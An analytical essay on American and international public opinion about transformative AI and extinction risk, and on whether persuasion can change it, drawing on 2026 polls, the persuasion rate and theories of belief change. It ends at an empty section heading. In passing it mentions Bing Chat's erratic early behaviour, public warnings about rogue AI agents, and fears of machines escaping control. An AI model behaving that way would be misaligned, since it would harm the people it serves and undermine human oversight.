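# Public attitudes toward transformative AI, and whether argument or education can change them

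## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, pollsters in many countries have asked people what they think of artificial intelligence (AI), and campaigners have tried to change public opinion. Some of those campaigners believe that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans, and they want governments to slow or stop its development. Whether argument or education can persuade the public of such views is a factual question, but people often answer it by analogy. One analogy is with creationism, which pollsters usually define as the view that God created humans in their present form within about the last 10,000 years. Many Americans still hold that view after a century of science education. By this reasoning, if biology teachers could not change that belief, essays and videos about AI are unlikely to change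 attitudes either.

Transformative AI is AI able to change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition covers only the system's effects, not how it works or whether it resembles a human mind. Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. A person can expect transformative AI and think it perfectly safe. Both ideas are narrower than "AI", which people answering a poll may take to mean the chatbot on their phone or the software that screens job applications. A poll in which most people dislike AI therefore may not show anything about their views on transformative AI.

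### Belief, attitude, salience, behaviour

"Changing public opinion" can mean changing at least four things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. A belief is what someone takes to be true, such as that machines will outthink humans within twenty years. An attitude is how far someone is for or against something, such as a ban on training larger AI systems. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Behaviour is what people do about an issue, such as voting, writing to a legislator, joining a march or stopping using a product.

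A voter may think extinction by AI quite possible, favour a ban, rank the issue well below rent and hospitals, and choose a candidate on tax. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a post calling for a mass movement, Wilson finds it odd that more Americans rate AI-caused extinction as at least moderately likely within 50 years than worry a lot about AI. He concludes that the public has not grasped the implications. He may be right, but people would give the same answers if they held the belief at low salience, or if they had no belief until the pollster asked. Survey researchers use the term non-attitude for an answer that someone with no settled view makes up on the spot, and such answers may be common on a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

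People can also form firm attitudes toward a technology without believing much about it. Grace (2022) observes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who simply disliked genetic engineering did a lot to hold it back without needing to know how it works. If that is right, a campaigner who only wants to slow AI does not need the public to understand it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) emphasize salience instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that the public already leans towards strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low, and that elites and institutions settle policy on such issues. On their account, a campaign could fully persuade the public and still not change the law.

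### The deficit model

Much outreach assumes that people reject a science or technology because they lack knowledge, so that teaching will win them over. This is the deficit model. People usually trace it to *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The group that wrote it, chaired by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, argued that a public with a better grasp of science would make the country more prosperous and make better public and private decisions. The group also told scientists that they had a duty to explain their work. The name "deficit model" came later from critics, the best known of whom is the sociologist Brian Wynne.

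Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain deposited radioactive caesium from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Officials restricted the sale of sheep and told the farmers to expect the problem to pass within weeks. They based that forecast on how caesium behaves in clay soils. In the acid, peaty soil of the fells, the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating it, so the restrictions lasted for years. The farmers knew things about their land and flocks that the experts had not asked about. They stopped trusting official advice because of the advisers' record, so teaching them more physics would not have addressed their complaint.

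Another objection is that people who know more science are only slightly more favourable towards it, which Nick Allum and colleagues found in 2008 by pooling 193 surveys from 40 countries. People can also know a theory well and still reject it, so researchers distinguish knowledge of evolution from acceptance of it.

None of this refutes the deficit model for every subject. Even if the correlation is weak across whole populations, a particular lesson may still change some people's minds, and people may really lack knowledge about a new subject. Grace suspects that many people assume somebody wrote modern AI systems line by line, and that they might worry more if they learned that the makers don't understand the systems' inner workings either. Wilson goes further, writing after many talks with friends and family that scepticism about AI risk "stems from a lack of understanding of what the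 risks are". This states the deficit model almost without qualification, and his evidence is those talks, in which he was trying to persuade the other person.

### The pessimistic and the optimistic argument

Spelled out, the argument from creationism runs as follows.

1. Creationism kept a large following in the United States through about a century of science education.
2. It lasted because beliefs of that kind resist argument and evidence.
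3. Beliefs about transformative AI are like creationism in the respect that matters.
4. Therefore argument aimed at the mass public will not change opinion about AI.

Long-running polls roughly confirm that creationism has persisted, but the explanation for its persistence is much less certain. Creationism might also have lasted because many pupils never had a proper lesson on evolution, or because churches taught the opposite every week while schools gave the subject a few hours. In either case, we could learn little from a steady poll figure about how people respond to a good argument without a competing influence.

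The comparison between creationism and AI is also doubtful. For many believers, creationism is tied to their religion, family and congregation, and giving it up puts those ties at risk. Few people have as much to lose by changing their minds about superintelligence, at least so far, so their opinions might change easily (and change back just as easily). And the conclusion is about "opinion" in general, but the persistence of beliefs about human origins is weak evidence about whether voters will come to rank AI higher, or vote on it.

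The optimistic argument starts from the public's unfamiliarity with the subject.

1. Most people have never met the main arguments about AI risk and hold no firm view against them.
2. The central argument is simple: it is dangerous to build something much smarter than people without knowing how to control it.
3. People who hear that argument tend to grow more worried and to want restraint.
4. Elected governments respond to what voters want.
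5. Therefore argument aimed at the mass public can change policy.

The optimistic argument depends mainly on two steps. The first is that hearing about the issue leads people to worry, which is the deficit model applied to AI. Advocates support this step with message tests, which study how people respond to different wordings or themes. The second is that worry leads to policy, which happens only if salience also rises. Optimists must also account for AI companies and their investors, who can address the public too, since people with no firm view can be persuaded by whoever reaches them.

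### The dispute within AI safety

People working in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, deliberately avoided engaging the public for years. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that they feared loud warnings about an enormously powerful machine might set off a race to build one. The fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warning to many readers but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. People who reasoned this way could still believe that the public would respond to argument, because their worry was about which part of the argument people would take in.

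Others did think mass persuasion was hopeless. One objection Grace had heard from colleagues was that one can hardly convince AI professors, "let alone any real fraction of humanity". She answers mostly from personal experience. She had talked about AI risk with strangers for years without trouble; a makeup artist ranted to her about the dangers, and a driver in Santiago eagerly agreed. She guesses that immovable sceptics are concentrated in the intellectual circles nearest to the AI risk debate. She calls herself "pretty non-confident" about this, and her caution is justified, since it is easy for a driver to agree with a passenger. Her other example is how fast people changed their minds in February 2020 as the coronavirus spread, but they were responding to events rather than argument. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* also looks to events to change minds. It notes that the erratic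 early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat seemed to move some sceptics, and urges the field to be ready for the next such scare.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications strategy (MIRI 2024) named policymakers and their staff as the main audience, because MIRI believed they would pass strong enough laws only if they truly understood the danger. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, since elected politicians like to please constituents, but it left protests and grassroots organising to others. Transformer reports that by 2026 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had toured with a book for general readers and spoken at a street protest in San Francisco.

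In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement at all. Most of his reasons would hold even if a trial showed that argument can change many minds. He argues that useful safety policy keeps changing as the technology does, and that a mass movement cannot change its demands that fast. He also argues that campaigners for more popular causes, such as protecting jobs or opposing big technology firms, would take the movement over. Opponents would dismiss real public concern as the product of paid organisers, and the movement's excesses would damage the experts' credibility. He does doubt that complicated arguments about loss of control could sustain a movement by themselves. But he thinks the public already broadly supports regulation, and he fears that campaigners will squander that support.

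Some who want to rouse the public would not open with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hold that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives, so they would talk about jobs and children instead. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes a similar view but grants that the blunt message worked on another audience. By its account, three people at the campaign group ControlAI used it to get over a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back safety measures. The disagreement is partly about which of the four things to change. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to general audiences, was talking about behaviour when he told Transformer that the task is not to persuade people that superintelligence is bad. "It’s about persuading people that they can make a difference," he said.

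### What each kind of study can show

A survey records what people answer at one time. If researchers draw a probability sample, picking respondents at random from the population, they can estimate how common a view is, and by repeating the question they can follow a trend. But they cannot easily tell what caused it. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) describes how Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and colleagues followed American voters through presidential campaigns in the 1940s and 1950s. They found that very few voters switched parties, and that those most exposed to the campaigns were if anything less likely to switch. People who follow a campaign closely may have made up their minds long before it began, so this finding does not prove that campaigning is useless.

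In a natural experiment, a law or an accident, rather than a researcher, determines who is exposed to something. DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used the uneven spread of the Fox News channel across American cable systems between 1996 and 2000. After they adjusted for known differences between towns, which towns got the channel was largely a matter of chance, so they could compare votes in towns with and without it. Studies of this kind measure the effects of exposure in ordinary life, sometimes over years. Their results are reliable only if exposure was effectively random, since otherwise the towns may vote differently because of some unnoticed difference between them.

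A randomised experiment uses chance to decide who receives a message and who goes into a control group that does not. If enough people take part, the groups will be alike on average in everything but the message, so a difference larger than luck would produce must come from the message. In a small pilot, Wilson assigned 100 people to one of four texts on AI risk and asked whether reading it had made them more concerned. Most said it had. But no group read something unrelated, so he could compare the texts only with each other, and people are unreliable judges of how their own views have changed. Even a well-run experiment usually covers a short time and people who have agreed to read the message. A leaflet that persuades people who are paid to read it may have no effect at home, where they can throw it away unread.

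### The persuasion rate

Studies differ in how many people a message reached and how many already agreed, so raw differences between groups are hard to compare. Economists often use the persuasion rate: the share of people not already convinced whom a message convinces, among those it reaches. DellaVigna and Gentzkow, whose review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2010, write it in a form equivalent to

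f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / [(e_T − e_C) × (1 − y_0)]

where y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated and control groups that do what the persuader wants, e_T and e_C are the shares of each group that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would have done it with no message at all. Researchers rarely observe y_0 and usually put the control group's figure in its place.

Suppose a message reaches everyone in a treated group and nobody in a control group, and 46% of the treated group then agree with a statement about AI, compared with 40% of the control group. Agreement differs by 0.06, exposure differs by 1, and the share left to convince is 0.60. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.06/0.60, or 10%.

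A message can have a small raw effect but a high persuasion rate. In the review's example, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point, but only a tenth of the treated group received one and 80% would have voted anyway. The letters therefore persuaded 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. If researchers do not know who read a message and assume that everyone did, the rate they calculate is a lower bound.

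DellaVigna and Gentzkow based their comparison on behaviour such as buying, voting and donating, and left out studies that mainly measured self-reported attitudes. Applying the rate to poll answers, as in the example of 46% against 40%, goes beyond that use, because ticking "agree" takes less effort than going out to vote. The formula also subtracts anyone the message drives away. If the message wins over nine people in a hundred and drives away three, the rate is still 10%, although it convinced nine of the sixty who would not have agreed without it, or 15%.

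The usual calculation can also overstate the true causal rate, which is the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts because of it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* argues that this happens often. Suppose a message reaches half the treated group and raises agreement in the whole group by three percentage points, with 60% unconvinced beforehand. The formula again gives 10%, or 0.03/(0.5 × 0.6). But if 80% of the people it reached were unconvinced beforehand, a six-point gain among them is a rate of only 7.5%, or 0.06/0.8.

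The formula is hard to apply to creationism. A share of believers that stays level for decades suggests a persuasion rate near zero only if schools actually taught evolution to the pupils concerned, making the difference in exposure large, and if nobody was teaching them the opposite with equal success.

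## What surveys find about public views of AI

To calculate a persuasion rate for a message about AI, a researcher needs to know how many people already agreed with it. Most Americans already agree with the campaigners on several points. In polls from 2026, majorities thought that AI was developing too fast and wanted more regulation, and about three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. It is harder to tell how settled these opinions are, and few people seem to treat AI as a priority.

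The best figures come from probability samples, but even in these, few of the people approached take part. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research institute in Washington, recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the response rates for a survey Pew ran in February. Of the people Pew first approached, 12% responded. Of those, 74% agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the active members invited took part, which leaves about 3% of the original number. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party, religion and more, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as greater curiosity about technology among people who join survey panels.

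Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can produce much larger errors. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, describes an opt-in poll in which a fifth of young adults in the United States endorsed the claim that the Holocaust never happened. Pew then put the question to its own panel, and the figure was only 3%.

### The overall view

Roser compared five probability surveys from 2026, and in all five more people viewed AI negatively than positively, though the pollsters asked different questions. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June, 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup asked about AI's harm and good to society (*Americans Cool Toward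 AI*, 2026), and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about its impact on the country over ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Survey and dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June, from McClain and Park | 3,488 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
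| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Harm or good to society | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March, from Roser | 1,397 | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | None | 34% |

The fifth survey, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October, had 2,545 respondents. In it, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

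Much of the variation comes from whether a survey offers a middle answer. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and about half did. Quinnipiac didn't offer that option, and its positive share was almost four times Gallup's. If the two samples held the same opinions, about 25 percentage points of Gallup's middle group would choose "more good" without the middle option, and about 16 points would choose "more harm". This group may therefore lean slightly in AI's favour, and Pew's ratio of more than five to one probably exaggerates how lopsided opinion is. Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or about people's own lives, which is what Quinnipiac asked about. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally.

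Other differences between polls are harder to explain. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, from late February and early March, in which 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that the firm HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July and found 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable. More than a quarter of NBC's voters took neither side, compared with 8% of HarrisX's, but even if all of NBC's neutral voters had been favourable, its result would have been only 54% favourable and 46% negative. Opinion did not swing between the two polls either, because the Annenberg panel gave nearly the same answers in summer as in spring. HarrisX's result is an outlier, perhaps because it reached different people or because its earlier questions put them in a better mood.

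People answering survey questions about AI are mostly thinking of products they know. When Pew asked in February for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Opinion also depends heavily on how AI is used. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected AI to help medical research, while 69% expected it to harm privacy and 61% expected it to harm children's safety online.

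Most people who dislike AI's effects don't seem to reject the technology outright, either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it.

The usual early baseline is a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Supporters of developing AI outnumbered opponents by 41% to 22%, but 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about something close to transformative AI: machines able to do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person. On balance, 34% expected such machines to be harmful and 26% expected them to be beneficial, and 12% chose the worst option,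 "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Some wariness of very advanced AI therefore predates the chatbots. The 41% is not directly comparable with Pew's 9%, because people can support developing a technology and still worry about its use.

### Pace, regulation and trust

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Pew survey in February, which offered a "not sure" answer, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, with 16% not sure (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of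 Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). The "too quickly" share was almost the same whether or not people could answer "not sure", so pressing unsure people for an answer probably did not create the majority in the AP-NORC poll. In October, Pew surveyed 5,273 adults and found that worry about the pace had spread (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

Support for a halt depends much more on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), which offered four options, 30% of adults surveyed wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that the public wanted to slow AI but not stop it. But when the progressive polling firm Data for Progress described a bill to pause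 advanced AI until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence, more than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with it, according to the news site Common Dreams.

These results are compatible. A voter who would pick "slow down" from a list of four options may still say yes to a pause when the only alternative is no. The bill also included guardrails, which 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought were important to have. A campaigner for a shutdown, such as MIRI, can truthfully cite two-thirds support, though an opponent can point out that fewer than a third choose a stop when offered something milder.

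The public is less divided on regulation. In the summer Annenberg survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But most people have little trust in those who would have to put such rules into practice. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

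### Three ways of asking about extinction

In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said "very" and 35% said "somewhat", for a total of 73%. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a much lower figure from a poll by the magazine The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In an opt-in sample asked to name possible causes of human extinction, about a third named AI without prompting.

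Quinnipiac's question measures concern about a possibility. A passenger who learned that his plane had a 10% chance of crashing would be very concerned, though he would still expect to land. The Argument's question measures how likely people think an outcome is, and the same passenger would answer that a crash was unlikely. The open question measures what comes to mind. A respondent may name AI while thinking extinction improbable, or name nuclear war and asteroids despite worrying a good deal about AI.

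One population could therefore produce all three figures. In a group of a hundred people, 27 might think extinction by AI likely, 46 might think it unlikely but too probable to ignore, and 27 might dismiss it. Seventy-three would then be concerned, and a third of the group might think of AI unprompted, some from each of the two concerned groups. The polls also differed in whom they asked and when, and Quinnipiac's came after a month of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

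Roser reads the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if any chance above zero counts as a risk. But the question itself suggests the idea to respondents, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. The question also doesn't specify how the threat would arise. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or armies rather than machines escaping control.

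The choice of question also changes how many people a campaign seems to have left to convince, and therefore its persuasion rate, which is the share of those people it convinces. If a message convinces five people in every hundred, the rate is about 19% when the aim is to make people concerned, because only 27 weren't already, and about 7% when the aim is to make them think extinction likely, because 73 didn't already think so.

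### Salience

In The Argument's poll, just 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. In total, 27% thought extinction likely, but a quarter of all voters thought so and still left AI off their list. That leaves only about 2% of voters who held that belief and also listed AI, or about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. In this poll, then, people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than voters in general to prioritize the issue. This is a problem for the optimistic argument, which depends on worry turning into political demand. Perhaps the people who hold this belief feel powerless, or perhaps many of the "likely" answers were non-attitudes.

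Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see it in their lives. He points out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which he calls the two most exposed to AI. He also compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it.

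The 6% figure dates from early summer, before the warnings of September and the midterm campaign, in which data centres became a prominent issue in several major races. AI may well have become more salient since. Questions about importance are a poor substitute for a ranking, because people can rate everything as important, whereas they have to choose when asked for their top two issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers.

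### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse developed the idea of non-attitudes in the 1960s, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many people switched sides between interviews in no apparent pattern, while the national totals hardly moved. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and were answering more or less at random. Later researchers invented issues to see who would respond. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion.

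Letting people say they don't know is a simple safeguard against recording opinions they don't hold. In Pew's February survey, half of those who had heard nothing about AI were "not sure" how it would affect society, compared with 8% of those who had heard a lot. Only 127 people had heard nothing, so the estimate for that group could be off by ten points, but the least informed do seem willing to say they are unsure when given the option. Some people with no view may still choose "equally positive and negative" because it is a comfortable answer.

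Converse's own method, interviewing the same people twice, gives a stronger test. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer 2026. Answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation for people's reports of how often they used AI was similar, at 0.66. If some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random, with the same average and spread, the correlation would equal the share with a fixed opinion, so 0.64 would mean that about 36% answered at random.

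That estimate is rough. Some people will have changed their minds within four months or misread the scale, which lowers the correlation even if everyone has a real opinion. Other factors may raise it. The calculation covers only 1,089 people, apparently because it leaves out those who were unsure in either interview, and a person with no view of AI may answer consistently out of general gloom about the world. Still, the correlation could not be this high if most people were making up their answers on the spot. A low correlation can also reflect real changes of opinion. The correlation for views on new local data centres was 0.55, but opposition to them rose by 12 points among the same people, which random answering would not explain.

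### Who holds which views

Women are warier of AI than men. In Pew's February survey, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to be bad for society, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected it to be good. People in upper-income families were also more likely to expect a good effect than those in lower-income families (23% against 14%). Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected good than harm.

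Differences between age groups depend on the question. In Pew's June survey, people over 65 were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (59%), with adults under 30 close behind (55%). But in the Annenberg survey that summer, people over 65 were the least likely to expect AI to be bad for the country (30%), and adults under 30 were the most likely (47%). Older people may be concerned about AI in daily life without expecting it to harm the country.

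Party differences on AI are small by American standards. Roser reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited. The gap is wider on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying development is too fast, according to Labow. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a spring survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Public opinion on AI is thus less tied to party than opinion on most issues, although voters' trust in the government to regulate AI already depends partly on who is in office.

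Evidence on religion is thinner, although the analogy with creationism depends heavily on it. In a Fox News (2026) poll of voters in April, 52% of Catholics viewed AI favourably, about the same as the 53% of Republicans. The Catholic figure combines devout Catholics with those who never attend Mass, and it may reflect party or income rather than faith. Pew has found that very religious Americans are more likely than others to regard brain implants as meddling with nature, so some uses of AI could provoke religious objections. But these polls show no religious divide like the one over human origins.

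### Education, knowledge and use

People with more schooling tend to like AI better. Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that 57% of college graduates supported developing it, against 29% of people with no more than a high-school education. In the 2026 Fox poll, women without a college degree were among the most negative groups, with 60% viewing AI unfavourably. Campaigners who expect education to make people worry about AI would predict the opposite correlation, though graduates also earn more and may expect to gain more from AI.

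People who use AI also tend to be less pessimistic about it. Among people in the summer Annenberg survey who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country and 9% expected it to be good. Heavy users split evenly, at 29% each. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of people who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike it may also avoid it. Young adults are an exception, since they use chatbots more than older people but are the most pessimistic about AI's effects on society. Most heavy users still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (63%, compared with 71% of non-users).

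Whether people who know more about AI view it more favourably depends on how researchers define knowledge. In Pew's February survey, 20% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. The shares expecting a negative effect were almost the same, at 39% and 41%. People who had heard a lot were also less often unsure. However, respondents themselves reported how much they had heard, and people may hear a great deal about AI without learning how it works.

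Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found across several studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who scored lower on questions about AI were more willing to use it. These people were more likely to find AI magical, and their sense of awe attracted them to it, even though they tended to see it as less capable and less ethical and to fear its impact more.

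These findings are consistent if willingness to use AI is treated separately from opinion about its effects. A person may find a chatbot enchanting and still fear what AI will do to humanity, while an engineer may feel neither enchantment nor fear. This is discouraging for the deficit model, because teaching people how AI works might both dampen their enthusiasm for using it and calm their fears about it. Neither the companies nor the safety campaigners can therefore assume that a better-informed public would agree with them. However, all of this evidence is correlational.

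### Other countries

Americans are unusually wary of AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact* puts the share at only 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. Across the 25 countries, women, older people and people with less education were more likely to be concerned, much as in the United States, so these group differences are more consistent between countries than the overall level of concern.

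Pew surveyed attitudes toward AI again in 2026, this time in 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. Wealth alone does not produce concern, however, since South Korea is wealthy and its level of concern was low in 2025.

Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries did not include China, but a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries did. In the Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The true gap may be smaller, because Ipsos interviews people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The question was only about products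 and services, and people who like those could still fear an AI system that nobody can switch off.

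## Theories of why people change or keep their beliefs

Surveys record what people think about AI but not what would change their minds. The argument from creationism assumes that beliefs of that kind resist argument. Psychologists and political scientists have developed several other accounts of persuasion, most of which can explain why creationism lasted without implying that argument is useless. These accounts differ on what an argument about AI should achieve.

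### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule states how a person should revise a probability when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears an expert at an AI company warn of one. If she thinks such a warning is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, her odds become 3 to 19, or 13.6%. Ben also starts at 5%, but he thinks the warning is hype, because a company with a harmless product has more to gain by boasting of its power. If he thinks the warning is only 0.8 times as likely when the danger is real, his odds become 0.8 to 19, or 4.0%.

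Ann and Ben both followed the rule, but their beliefs moved in opposite directions because they trusted the speaker differently. The calculation can include that trust. Suppose a sincere expert would give the warning with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't, while a promoter would give it with probabilities of 40% and 50%. Ann is sure the speaker is a sincere expert, and Ben is sure he is a promoter. Someone who thinks the two equally likely would average the figures, getting 50% and 35%, and her belief would rise to 7.0%. On these numbers, the warning lowers belief only in listeners who think there is less than a 20% chance that the speaker is sincere. Repetition widens the disagreement, and after three independent warnings Ann's belief would be 59% and Ben's 2.6%.

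People who see the same evidence can move further apart in their beliefs even when they agree on how the evidence came about and differ only in their starting beliefs. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) proved that this can happen only if some factor besides the claim in question also affects the evidence. They applied this to a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, in which people read a story about church leaders covering up evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Strong believers became more certain of their faith, and less religious readers became less certain. In Jern and colleagues' model, believers expect their faith to be challenged, so a challenge fits what they already believe. With the probabilities they chose, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87% and a sceptic's falls from 18% to 14%.

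They claim only that Batson's results cannot rule out that his readers reasoned this way. When they drew the probabilities at random, beliefs diverged in 5% to 12% of trials, so divergence is possible but not typical. Still, a pupil whose pastor has warned her that the world will attack the Bible could reasonably take a biology lesson as one of those attacks. The nearest equivalent for AI is Ben's suspicion that companies talk up the danger to sell their product.

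A weakness of the Bayesian theory is that it can fit almost any response to evidence. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who treats footage of a rocket launch as further proof that NASA faked the Moon landings, since NASA would broadcast such footage to maintain the hoax. This person may still be updating their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. To make the theory testable, researchers have to add assumptions, such as that nobody counts a message in favour of a claim as evidence against it.

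Under standard Bayesian theory, polarisation that people can foresee is irrational. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that the theory requires a person's present opinion to equal her best estimate of her future rational opinion. If a student can foresee that joining a creationist congregation will make her doubt evolution, she should doubt it already or discount what she will hear there. People often foresee such changes in themselves. Dorst thinks these changes may still be rational, but he has to give up some of the standard assumptions to defend that view.

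### Parallel persuasion

Coppock, a political scientist, argues that persuasive information shifts the views of everyone who receives it in the same direction and by about the same amount, typically around five percentage points. Groups that were far apart before therefore remain far apart. Ten days later, a third to a half of the effect remains. Coppock leaves open what mechanism produces this pattern.

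He thinks people miss this because they confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it. In his example, a progressive argues with her conservative uncle over Thanksgiving dinner and ends up furious with him. She likes the idea of a border wall even less than before, because she now associates it with people like him. But his arguments also leave her slightly more willing to spend money on other kinds of border security.

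On this account, creationism could have lasted even if every biology lesson slightly weakened belief in it, because the effects faded or sermons cancelled them. An argument about AI risk, or a reassuring advertisement from an AI company, should move Democrats and Republicans, or churchgoers and atheists, by similar small amounts.

It is less clear whether this regularity holds outside experiments. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist John Sides noted that Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many issues, and asked how often people receive information without a signal of which side it comes from. Andrew Little, another critic, replied that partisans could respond identically to the same information and still drift apart if they see different information. His reply applies well to creationism, since a child in a devout family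 and a child in a secular one may get the same biology lesson but share little other information.

### Motivated reasoning and identity

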